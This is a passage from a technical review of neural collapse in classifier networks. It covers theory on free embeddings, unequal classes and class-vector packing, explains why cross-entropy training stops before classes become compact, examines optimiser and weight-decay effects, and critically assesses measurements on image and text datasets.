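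Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, describe two broader criticisms of the free-embedding theory. The first is that gradient descent moves free embeddings differently from a network's embeddings. The second is that the theory penalises an embedding's length, whereas weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce it, which depend on the data.

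Súkeník and colleagues address the second complaint for deep networks with a theorem that covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and ResNets, a family of image networks. Both consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input, and a normalisation step before the last layer gives every embedding the same length. They consider the full training problem, with weight decay on the layers, and prove that all its global minima approach neural collapse as the number of blocks L grows. The remaining distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L.

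The proof works because many small corrections incur a smaller total weight penalty than one large one. For example, L blocks can multiply a number by eᵃ if each multiplies it by about 1 + a/L. Each block then needs a weight of a/L, and the squared weights add up to a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. A deep enough network can therefore move its training examples to any positions with almost no penalty. Only the penalty on the last layer still matters, so the problem reduces to the free-embedding problem.

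This version of the theorem covers blocks with one linear layer. Blocks more often have two, and then the total penalty no longer shrinks with depth. A two-layer block can multiply by 1 + x² with two weights of size x, so x has to be about √(a/L). For these blocks, Súkeník and colleagues have to assume that the penalty on the earlier layers weakens as the network gets deeper. They show that with a constant penalty, even the global minimum does not approach collapse for some datasets.

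The theorem therefore resolves the objection about cost for some architectures, but not the objection about training, because it describes global minima and does not show that gradient descent reaches them. The experiments give some evidence that it does, since the measures of neural collapse improved with depth in networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained by gradient descent.

The construction in the proof also moves the training examples one at a time and would work equally well with random labels, so it doesn't show where new inputs would end up. E and Wojtowytsch raised a similar doubt in 2020, asking whether collapse is desirable or merely optimal among functions so flexible that they guarantee nothing about new data.

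### Unequal classes

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the usual conditions for neural collapse as equal class sizes, at most d + 1 classes, and labels without noise. Labels are noisy in language modelling because the same text can have several continuations, and most real datasets have unequal class sizes.

Class sizes matter when the penalty falls on class vectors, because all the examples of a class share one vector, and a rare class has few examples whose lower loss can offset the penalty on that vector. Class sizes would make no difference if the limit on length applied separately to each example's logits, because Beggas's result would then fix the best logits for each example independently.

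The penalties of Zhu and colleagues make it possible to calculate when a rare class is too small. Take two classes with m examples each, out of N in total, and suppose they share one class vector and one embedding, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. To separate them, move their class vectors a small distance ε in opposite directions along an unused dimension, and their embeddings a distance δ in the same way. The loss on each of the 2m examples falls by about εδ, which lowers the average loss by 2mεδ/N. The penalties rise by λ_W ε² + λ_H mδ², and for a given product εδ the smallest possible rise is 2εδ√(mλ_W λ_H). Separation therefore pays only if

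√m/N > √(λ_W λ_H)

Otherwise the two classes remain merged at the global minimum. The local calculation gives the exact threshold because the penalised problem is convex in the logits when d ≥ K.

For example, suppose there are six classes and 10,000 examples, and λ_W and λ_H are both 0.002. Two equally rare classes then stay apart only if each has more than 400 examples. If all six classes are the same size, each has about 1,667 examples and the optimum is a regular simplex. If four classes have 2,400 examples each and the other two have 200 each, the two small classes merge completely. The classifier with the lowest penalised loss then cannot distinguish them, even though other arrangements classify every training example correctly. When all classes are the same size, the same threshold applies to all of them at once, so penalties that are too large shrink every vector to zero.

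Fang, He, Long and Su named this effect minority collapse in 2021. The gradients described earlier also push the class vectors of rare classes in similar directions, but in minority collapse the crowding is a property of the minimum, so longer training would not remove it. Weaker penalties lower the threshold. Some methods fix the class vectors in advance to keep them apart. Thrampoulidis and colleagues (2022) and Hong and Ling (2024), among others, later derived optimal arrangements for classes of unequal size. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect neural collapse to be optimal in such cases.

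### More classes than a simplex can hold

A plane has room for a regular simplex of three classes but not four. To find the best arrangement of four, start with class vectors at the corners of a rectangle, (±cos α, ±sin α), and give an example of the first class the embedding (cos φ, sin φ). Its loss under normalised softmax splits into two parts:

ln(1 + e^(−2γx)) + ln(1 + e^(−2γy)), where x = cos α cos φ and y = sin α sin φ

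The sum x + y equals cos(α − φ), so it is at most 1. Both parts of the loss are convex and fall as x or y grows, so the loss is lowest at x = y = 1/2. This requires α and φ to be 45 degrees, which turns the rectangle into a square and puts the embedding on its class vector. The other three classes follow by symmetry.

With four classes in two dimensions, each class is still perfectly compact, but the classes are no longer all the same distance apart. Each has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class opposite it. The loss is 2 ln(1 + e^(−γ)), or 0.013 at γ = 5. In three dimensions, the four classes could form a regular tetrahedron, which would lower the loss to 0.004 at the same γ.

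For larger numbers of classes, *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the limit of a large scale factor, where the loss depends mainly on the smallest lead of a correct class over a wrong one. Maximising that lead is a packing problem on the sphere, in which each class vector should be as far as possible from the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). This distance is 1 for the square, where the nearest point of the hull is the origin, but only 0.87 for a rectangle whose closest corners are 60 degrees apart.

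Jiang and colleagues call the best arrangement a softmax code. They prove that the classes also become compact and align with their class vectors, but only under technical conditions on the packing.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, penalise vector length instead. As the penalties approach zero, their optimum minimises the largest cosine between any two class vectors. They say this arrangement is a Grassmannian frame, but they define such a frame as one that minimises the largest absolute cosine. For four classes in two dimensions, the square is the right arrangement for classification but is not a Grassmannian frame. Its opposite corners have cosine −1, so its largest absolute cosine is 1, whereas vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees reach 0.71. The condition that the penalties approach zero also matters in practice, since Jiang and colleagues found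 that weight decay does not produce equal lengths or equal spacing when there are many classes.

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) solved the packing problem for d + 2 to 2d classes. In this range, the largest cosine between class vectors cannot be below 0. An arrangement is optimal in the limit of large γ exactly when its largest cosine is 0, so that no two class vectors form an acute angle. Every embedding then coincides with its class vector, so each class stays compact without extra conditions.

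Many arrangements tie in this limit. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair perpendicular to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. At a finite scale factor the losses differ slightly:

| Arrangement of six classes | Loss at γ = 1 | Loss at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron and opposite pair | 0.9373 | 0.000124 |
| Two triangles | 0.9361 | 0.000137 |

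At γ = 10, almost all the loss comes from pairs of classes at right angles. A class has 2.67 such neighbours on average in the first arrangement and 3 in the second. Alcala and colleagues prove in general that, among the tied arrangements, a large γ favours one big simplex plus opposite pairs, while a small γ favours simplices of nearly equal size. They do not compare arrangements that are suboptimal in the limit, so one of those may minimise the loss at a finite γ.

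With more than 2d classes in d dimensions, some pair of class vectors must form an acute angle, and mathematicians know the best packing in only a few cases. Lu and Steinerberger show that as the number of classes grows without limit in a fixed dimension, the vectors that minimise cross-entropy spread uniformly over the sphere.

Yaras and colleagues placed 100 classes in a plane and compared vectors of fixed length with vectors of unrestricted length. When all vectors had length 1, they spread around the circle and the classifier got every example right, with an average loss of 3.84. With unrestricted lengths, the average loss was only 1.63, but the classifier got just 49.9% of the examples right. When lengths can vary, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better arrangement or even higher accuracy.

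When the spacing is uneven, the free-embedding theory with equal classes doesn't determine which class goes where, because swapping two classes along with their embeddings leaves the loss unchanged. Jiang and colleagues found that trained networks nevertheless tend to put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together, and that forcing a different assignment gave worse models. The preference must therefore come from the data and the network, which the theory leaves out.

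### Embeddings without negative entries

Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative dot product, so the feature vectors of two classes can be at most 90 degrees apart, however many dimensions there are.

The variance argument gives the best loss under this restriction as well. Non-negative dot products keep the global mean away from the origin, so the between-class variance of embeddings of length 1 is at most 1 − 1/K. The bound becomes

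average loss ≥ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−γ√(K/(K − 1))))

Perfectly compact, orthogonal classes attain it if the embedding dimension d is at least the number of classes K and each class vector points along its centred class mean. For two classes, the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the class vectors are (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

Subtracting the global mean from K orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a regular simplex, so this optimum still meets Papyan and colleagues' definition of neural collapse. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) reports a similar result for squared error without biases, where the best embeddings are orthogonal and centring turns them into a simplex.

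Biases can also accommodate a ReLU. Zhu and colleagues point out that adding one constant vector to all the embeddings can make every entry non-negative, and that suitable biases then restore the original logits. Cross-entropy stays the same, but the shift generally lengthens the embeddings and so raises the penalty on them. It also changes their cosines, so classes can look closer together when a search system compares raw embeddings by angle than when the last layer classifies them. The restriction to right angles is the greatest disadvantage when there are few classes, since the angles in a regular simplex of many classes are already close to 90 degrees.

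## Why does training stop before classes are compact and evenly spaced?

Neural collapse minimises cross-entropy when the vectors have limited length, but training usually ends well short of it. The gradient nearly disappears once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, which can happen while the embedding is still far from its class mean. The gradient disappears sooner when the gaps between classes are wide. Both effects occur in ordinary and normalised softmax. In ordinary softmax, the loss can also keep falling because the vectors get longer, even if their directions don't improve. Normalised softmax keeps the lengths constant, but a large scale factor γ then makes the gradient fade early.

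### The gradient fades once an example is right

In normalised softmax, the pull on an embedding toward its own class vector has strength γ(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

Suppose there are ten classes, and an embedding has cosine 0.7 with its own class vector and 0 with the other nine. The error probability is 9/(e^(0.7γ) + 9).

| γ | Error probability | Pull, γ(1 − p) |
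|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.00012 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Two members of a class can each have a cosine of 0.7 with their class vector and still be 91 degrees apart, on opposite sides of it. At γ = 64, training doesn't noticeably pull either one closer to the class vector. Single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. Ordinary softmax has the same problem, because the error probability depends only on the differences between logits. If the correct class's logit is 44.8 higher than those of nine other classes, the error probability is 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ whether or not the vectors have length 1.

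Normalised softmax reduces some spread that ordinary cross-entropy does not reduce, because an embedding of fixed length can turn toward its class vector only by shrinking its other components, including those along invisible directions. But this correction is also proportional to γ(1 − p), so it too fades as p approaches 1.

Li and colleagues prove that in normalised softmax, the speed at which the cosines approach their final values falls exponentially as γ rises, once every training example is classified correctly. They also prove that the speed falls in proportion to γ as γ approaches zero, because the error probability cannot exceed 1.

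They tested the first result by training a small image network on the MNIST handwritten digits with a fixed learning rate. They stopped once every example's cosine was within 0.0035 of 1 with its own class vector and within 0.0035 of −1/9, the value in a regular simplex, with every other class vector. This took 31 epochs (passes through the training set) at γ = 5, 435 at γ = 8 and 2,083 at γ = 9.5. They did not run γ = 10 because it would have taken more than 4,000. Below γ = 5 they used a stricter tolerance of 0.001, so those counts, such as 64 epochs at γ = 4, are not comparable with the others.

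The formula for the pull predicts a similar slowdown. Near the regular simplex, the error probability for ten classes is about 9e^(−10γ/9), which makes the pull about 18 times weaker at γ = 9 than at γ = 6. The number of epochs rose by a factor of 19, from 77 to 1,448.

Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each scale factor. The table gives their rescaled cosine scores for the training images. A regular simplex with perfectly compact classes would score 1 for compactness and 0.556 for separation.

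| γ | Training accuracy | Compactness | Separation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.24% | 0.965 | 0.526 | 25.81% |
| 1 | 79.50% | 0.998 | 0.555 | 61.54% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.555 | 78.95% |
| 16 | 100% | 0.862 | 0.394 | 78.91% |
| 64 | 100% | 0.766 | 0.221 | 77.46% |

Between γ = 2 and γ = 64, training accuracy rises slightly while compactness and separation both fall. At γ = 0.1, the classes score well on compactness, but the network classifies most images wrongly. Even if the classes were ideally arranged, the correct logit at this γ would lead the others by only 0.11, so small errors can change the predicted class.

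The trend is more reliable than the exact values, because the two scores at γ = 64 add up to slightly less than 1, which is impossible under the published formulas. The runs also used the same fixed training schedule, so a longer schedule or a higher learning rate might improve the clusters at γ = 16. No practical learning rate could make up for a pull of 10⁻¹⁷, however.

Large scale factors are still common, and Li and colleagues give 64 as a typical value in face recognition. A small γ causes a different problem when there are many classes. With 10,000 classes and a γ of 4, an embedding exactly on its class vector gets a probability of only 0.5% for that class if its cosine with every other class vector is 0. The loss then keeps pulling hard on examples already in the right place.

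### Wider separation weakens the pull within a class

He, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Softmax Dissection*, argue that cross-entropy entangles compactness with separation, so that progress on one reduces the pressure on the other. Let z be an embedding's cosine with its own class vector, and let M be the sum of exp(γ · cosine) over the wrong classes. The loss is

ln(1 + M e^(−γz))

When z is small, the loss is close to the straight line ln M − γz, which falls steeply as z rises. When z is large, the loss is close to zero and almost flat. The two lines meet at

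z = ln(M)/γ

He and colleagues treat this cosine as the approximate point where training stops pulling the embedding toward its class vector. At that cosine, the correct class has probability exactly one half, so the pull is still at half strength. As z rises further, the pull soon shrinks by a factor of about e for every additional 1/γ.

If all K − 1 wrong classes have the same cosine c, the stopping point is c + ln(K − 1)/γ. Lowering c, which moves the classes apart, lowers the stopping point by the same amount. For ten classes at γ = 16, the stopping point is 0.14 when c = 0 and 0.03 when c = −1/9, the simplex value.

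With 10,000 classes at cosine 0 and γ = 64, the stopping point is a cosine of about 0.14, or an angle of 82 degrees. Training continues to increase the cosine beyond this point, but the error probability falls to one in a million at a cosine of 0.36, still an angle of 69 degrees.

A cosine of 0 is a reasonable average for so many classes. He and colleagues drew 10,000 random 256-dimensional class vectors and found that nearly all pairs had cosines within 0.2 of zero. Training with softmax left the average unchanged and widened the distribution only a little. The spread around that average still matters because the few wrong classes closest to an embedding contribute most of M. If an embedding's cosines with the wrong classes vary as much as those of random 256-dimensional vectors, the stopping point rises to a cosine of about 0.26, or 75 degrees.

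The entanglement also works in the other direction. For a single wrong class, the push weakens once its cosine with the embedding falls below

ln(e^(γz) + M′)/γ

where M′ is M without that class. If z = 0.7 and γ = 64, this threshold is also about 0.7. A wrong class at cosine 0.5 then gets a probability of only 3 in a million, so it feels almost no push even though it is just 60 degrees from the embedding. Compact classes can therefore remain close to one another.

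To illustrate the effect, He and colleagues trained three-dimensional embeddings on photographs of five and then ten people from a large face collection. With five people, the classes were farther apart than with ten, and each class was more spread out. Embeddings normally have far more dimensions, so this example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. He and colleagues propose a loss with a fixed stopping point, while Li and colleagues favour one built from sigmoids, which compare each logit with a threshold.

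Ordinary softmax has the same entanglement, with logits in place of γ times the cosines. Its stopping point is a logit value, which does not correspond to a fixed angle because the vectors can change length.

### Longer vectors can replace better directions

Ordinary softmax puts no limit on the size of the logits. If the correct class's logit leads the others by u, the loss on a confident example is roughly e^(−u). The gradient is also about e^(−u), so if the lead grows at a rate proportional to the gradient, then after t steps the lead is roughly ln t and the loss is roughly 1/t.

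Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this into a theorem about training the last layer on fixed embeddings that it can classify perfectly. For almost every such dataset and a small enough learning rate, each class vector follows

w_k(t) = ŵ_k ln t + a bounded remainder

The vectors ŵ_k have the smallest total squared length of any class vectors for which every correct logit exceeds every other by at least 1. Training approaches their direction in the limit. The remainder keeps the class vectors off that direction, and its share of the total shrinks only as 1/ln t. From a thousand steps to a million, ln t doubles, so the error in direction roughly halves while the loss falls about a thousandfold. Halving the error again requires about a trillion steps in total.

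Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the overall size of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

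The theorem keeps the embeddings fixed, so it describes the class vectors and not the clusters. The four-point example shows how slowly the clusters can tighten when the embeddings also move. The two embeddings of class A, (4, 1) and (4, −1), start 28 degrees apart, with a loss of 0.0003. Only their first coordinates change, so the angle falls to 14 degrees when they reach (8, 1) and (8, −1). With very small gradient steps, the squared length of each class vector grows twice as fast as the squared first coordinate of each embedding. By then, the class vectors have grown from length 1 to 9.8, the correct class leads by 158, and the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹, which is lower than any real training run reaches.

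In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that gradient descent reaches neural collapse in the limit when the embeddings are free and nothing penalises their length. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, a number of classes that is a power of two, and a starting point from a special family, and it mainly concerns the spacing between classes. They also showed that progress slows exponentially as the logits grow, so training can stay near a different arrangement for a long time. In one simulation with eight classes, the logits started out a thousand times stronger along four of their seven independent directions than along the other three. The distance from neural collapse dropped briefly and then grew for the rest of the simulation, although it must eventually fall to zero. This is unlikely in a wide network with small random starting values, because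 the logits are already close to a regular simplex early in training.

Long vectors also make a low loss weaker evidence of compact classes. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, consider a network whose average loss is within ε of the minimum possible for the lengths of its vectors. They prove that in most classes the average within-class cosine falls short of 1 by at most a multiple of

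√ε · exp(cKαβ)/(αβ)

Here α and β are limits on the root-mean-square lengths of the embeddings and class vectors, and c is a constant. The product αβ has the same role as γ in normalised softmax. As it grows, the bound weakens exponentially, until a nearly minimal loss guarantees almost nothing about compactness. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual spread may be much smaller. In Pan and Cao's experiments, collapse was strongest with both high weight decay and batch normalisation, two methods that limit these lengths. Batch normalisation does so by rescaling each coordinate of the embeddings to a learned mean and variance.

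*Neural Collapse Dynamics* reports that when a small network was trained on MNIST with cross-entropy for 600 epochs, the trace ratio stayed between about 0.08 and 0.13, even though training accuracy reached 99% by epoch 20. The average length of the embeddings stayed between 11 and 25. In other runs, which switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the trace ratio fell below 0.01 within about another hundred epochs, and the average length fell to about 1. Squared error sets a fixed target for every logit, so longer embeddings cannot keep lowering the loss. The comparison is suggestive, but the run with cross-entropy alone used a single random seed, and its learning rate fell over time, which would have slowed training under any loss.

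Extra layers can further increase the benefit of length. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies models with several linear layers between the free embeddings and the logits. The logits in these models are a product of several matrices, and for a given total squared size of those matrices, the product is larger when the classes occupy fewer dimensions.

In a network with four linear layers and ten classes, neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart when spaced evenly around a circle, compared with 96 degrees in a regular simplex. Relative to the overall size of the logits, the smallest lead of a correct class's logit over the others is also 12 times smaller on the circle. But for the same total squared size of the matrices, the circle's logits are 20 times larger, so its smallest lead is 1.6 times larger. Once the matrices are large, the loss depends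 mainly on this smallest lead, so the circle has the lower loss.

Garrod and colleagues prove that the regular simplex is not the best arrangement in the long run with two linear layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes. It is still a local optimum, and random starting values in wide networks push training toward it, which may explain why low-dimensional arrangements are rare in practice. Classes are perfectly compact in both arrangements, so the two differ only in spacing.

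Large gradient steps can also leave a lasting error in direction. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the function e^(−x)y², which falls when x grows or y moves toward zero. Suppose training starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1 with a learning rate of 10. The first step overshoots and takes y to −1.9. The second takes y to 32.5 and x to 32.8. The function is now only about 6 × 10⁻¹², but its gradient is also almost zero, so y stays far from zero.

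Tarmoun and colleagues analyse linear classifiers, including ones trained with multiclass cross-entropy, on symmetric, linearly separable data. The direction of the weights converges to the ideal one in the limit, but large steps can leave a component perpendicular to it at any finite time, and in some cases amplify that component.

### Optimisers and weight decay

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can change how classes are arranged even when the training loss is nearly the same. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues tested this for ordinary softmax in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026). They planned 3,888 runs covering two image networks, three datasets, six optimisers, three learning rates, six levels of momentum and six of weight decay. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and they discarded runs with poor training accuracy.

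The six optimisers combined three basic methods with two forms of weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient computed on a small batch of examples. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and Signum uses only the sign of a running average of gradients. Coupled weight decay adds its penalty to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly. Adam with decoupled weight decay is called AdamW.

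The table shows two results for each of four optimisers. The first comes from a standard setting on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The second comes from the run with the best alignment between class vectors and class means, among runs with more than 99% training accuracy. Lower numbers are better.

| Optimiser | Usual within-class ratio | Unevenness of class means | Misalignment of class vectors and means |
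|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.10 |
| Adam, coupled | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.20 / 0.01 | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.49 |

In the standard setting, both decoupled versions have looser classes than the coupled ones. In the best runs, this difference disappears and AdamW has the most evenly spaced classes of the four, with only its alignment remaining poor.

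Zhao and colleagues explain the poor alignment through the sum of the class vectors, which is zero in a regular simplex. Because the gradients of the K logits sum to zero for every example, SGD on the loss never changes this sum, but weight decay shrinks it exponentially toward zero.

Methods that use only the sign of each gradient break this balance. With ten classes, an update can raise one entry by a fixed amount and lower the corresponding entries of the other nine by the same amount, so their sum falls by eight times that amount. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with perfectly collapsed embeddings, the sum settles at a nonzero value under decoupled weight decay. Coupled weight decay can reverse the signs of the updates once the weights are large enough, and the sum returns to zero if the learning rate shrinks suitably.

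If the class vectors have a nonzero sum, exact neural collapse is impossible, but this does not by itself harm the clusters. The vectors share a common component, which adds the same amount to every logit of an example and so leaves the loss and predictions unchanged. This shared component may account for much of AdamW's misalignment, and it is consistent with the compact, evenly spaced classes in AdamW's best run.

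Weight decay had a clearer effect. With every optimiser, increasing it brought the networks closer to neural collapse, as long as they could still learn the task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that collapse requires weight decay in training runs of practical length, although they do not rule out that it could eventually appear without weight decay. Too much weight decay can prevent collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 left the trace ratio stuck near 0.03 in the squared-error phase.

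Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, strengthened the effect of weight decay under SGD. Zhao and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9). The runs ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different neural collapse scores.

These results do not apply directly to normalised softmax, where shortening a class vector does not change its cosine with any embedding. Weight decay on the last layer therefore cannot limit the logits, whose range depends only on γ.

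## How spread out are the classes in trained networks?

In some published measurements, an image classifier's classes have shrunk almost to points, while in others, most of the variation in a language model lies within classes. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ widely in how hard the training data was, and also in how long the networks were trained and what was measured. Classes collapse most clearly on easy images, and mainly among the training examples.

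### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to a subset of ImageNet with 600 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. They used three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each pairing of family and dataset. For each of the 21 pairings, they kept the network with the lowest test error.

Papyan and colleagues minimised cross-entropy using SGD with momentum and weight decay, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. Training continued well past the point where the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The researchers set that point at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can stop a network from reaching 100%. Every class in a dataset had the same number of examples, and the networks trained on the same images in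 every epoch, without random crops or other alterations.

The usual ratio of within-class to between-class variation, tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, fell during training and kept falling long after the networks had fitted their training images. The centred class means became more equal in length, and the angles between them approached those of a regular simplex. The class vectors became more closely aligned with the means.

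The final values differ widely between datasets. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read the published curves for one network family as about 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet. On MNIST, the standard deviation within classes is therefore about 1% of the standard deviation between classes along a typical direction. On ImageNet, the average direction has more variance within classes than between them. The networks in the original experiments moved toward neural collapse on every dataset, but those trained on ImageNet were still far from it when training ended.

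### What the ratio means with a thousand classes

The networks classified more than 99% of their ImageNet training images correctly, even though a ratio of 1 suggests that the classes overlap. Such high accuracy is possible at this ratio because there are so many classes. Suppose the K class means form a regular simplex, and the variance within classes equals the variance between them along each of the K − 1 directions in which the means differ. Any two class means are then √(2K) within-class standard deviations apart, so the boundary halfway between them is √(K/2) standard deviations from each.

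That distance is 2.2 standard deviations for ten classes and 22 for a thousand. If each class is a Gaussian cloud, about 1.3% of its members lie closer to the mean of any given other class than to their own when there are ten classes, and practically none do when there are a thousand.

The thousand classes are easy to separate but spread out. Two members of the same class are typically 71% as far apart as two members of different classes, whereas in neural collapse this ratio would be zero.

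The ratio can also exaggerate the spread. A few directions in which the class means barely differ, like the weakest one in Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, could account for much of the ratio's high value.

### Harder data, looser classes

A simpler measure ranks the two datasets the same way. For each class, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues divide the typical distance of an embedding from its class mean by the length of that mean, then average over classes. They report 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.33 for ImageNet, which they take from Cui and colleagues (2024). They trained the MNIST network with their ImageNet settings, so those settings do not prevent collapse when the data are easy.

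This measure compares the spread of a class with the distance of its mean from the origin, not with the gaps between classes. At a value of 0.33, the within-class variance is 0.11 times the squared length of a class mean. The trace ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) is also about 0.11 if the thousand class means are at right angles to one another, but it doubles to about 0.22 if their average cosine is 0.5, because the means are then closer together.

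Both values are far below the ratio in the original ImageNet experiments, which was above 1. The networks were different, but using different measures could produce such a gap even for a single network. The trace ratio depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, while the usual ratio can depend heavily on the directions where the class means differ least.

An average over classes also hides large differences among them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified every test image in its best class but only 16% of those in its worst, and the embeddings of low-accuracy classes were more spread out. According to Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, Cui's team also found that the class vectors were nearly equal in length but unevenly spaced in angle, with wider gaps around the easy classes.

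Zhu, Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the remaining spread to the task's difficulty, which depends on the number of classes, the number of examples and the complexity of the images. MNIST and ImageNet differ in all three, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. The other causes they propose are early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, adding variation within each class.

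### Longer training is not always enough

Koromilas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary cross-entropy for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, nearly three times as long as in the original experiments. On CIFAR-100 the network reached perfect training accuracy, but the measures of neural collapse levelled off before reaching their ideal values. The table gives the results for the training images.

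| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Value in neural collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of class means | 8.6 | 57.1 | 9 and 99 |
| Effective rank of class vectors | 8.9 | 89.7 | 9 and 99 |
| Within-class effective rank | 22.5 | 96.4 | listed as 0 |
| Misalignment with class vectors | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Distance between same-class embeddings | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0 |

The first row gives good evidence about spacing. The ten class means of CIFAR-10 vary almost equally in all nine available directions. The hundred means of CIFAR-100 vary less evenly, with an effective rank of about 57 out of a possible 99. This could be because the network places similar classes near one another, as Jiang and colleagues found in other networks. Effective rank does not measure how far apart the means are.

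The class vectors of CIFAR-100 appear more evenly arranged than the means, but part of the difference comes from the formulas. The effective rank of the means uses variances, while that of the class vectors uses singular values, which behave like standard deviations. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the first formula would give the same uneven arrangement a lower effective rank than the second.

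The third row shows that the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 class spread over many directions. The spread could still be tiny, because scaling down a class's embeddings does not change their effective rank. Koromilas and colleagues interpret the row as high variance within classes, but it does not support that conclusion.

The last two rows are more informative about compactness, although their definitions are not entirely clear. The published formula for misalignment averages the squared distance between each embedding and its class vector. The reported values cannot all come from that formula, because one contrastive method scores exactly zero even though its same-class embeddings do not coincide. The values may instead compare class vectors with class means, but under either reading, cross-entropy left a substantial mismatch.

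If the last row gives average squared distances between embeddings scaled to length one, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the same class is 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. These correspond to angles of about 49 and 62 degrees, so each class is still far from collapsing to a single point after 1,000 epochs.

Differences in method may explain why longer training did not bring the classes closer to collapse. Koromilas and colleagues trained on random crops covering as little as a fifth of each image, so the network had to bring together different views of the same object. They also used a weight decay of 0.0001, compared with 0.0005 in the original CIFAR experiments, and Zhao and colleagues found that stronger weight decay brought networks closer to collapse. Because the two sets of experiments differ in both cropping and weight decay, we can't tell from them how much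 each contributed.

Networks can be slow to collapse, even on easy images. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* describes a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. Its measure of within-class spread first fell below 0.05 after 400 to 420 epochs, then levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, and never fell below 0.01 in 800 epochs. Because the final values come from a network trained partly with squared error, cross-entropy alone might have left more spread.

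### Ordinary fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune an already trained network, which means training it briefly on a new task. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise hair colours and types of bird, and BERT, a language network, to detect toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

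Hill and colleagues found that the usual within-class ratio dropped during the first few epochs and then stayed fairly constant. They saw no strong sign of collapse even after more than three times the standard number of training steps. The tasks had only two or three classes, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the result.

However, the measured embeddings may not be the ones that the last layer received. The 100,352 dimensions listed for ResNet-50 equal 2,048 values at each of 49 positions in the image, but the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 receives only the average over those positions. The figures for BERT are also multiples of its 768 dimensions per token, which suggests that the measurements included every token, whereas a BERT classifier normally uses only the first token's embedding. Some of the spread could therefore come from values that the last layer never received.

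The estimates were also noisy. Exact calculation would have needed at least about 150 gigabytes of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated the ratio from 10 random vectors for the image tasks and 3 for the text tasks. With two classes, Σ_B is nonzero in only one direction, so the relative error does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. For Gaussian random vectors, the standard error is at least 45% of the true ratio with 10 vectors and 82% with 3. Averaging over three training runs reduces it somewhat. This noise could hide moderate changes, but not a fall of several orders of magnitude like the one on MNIST.

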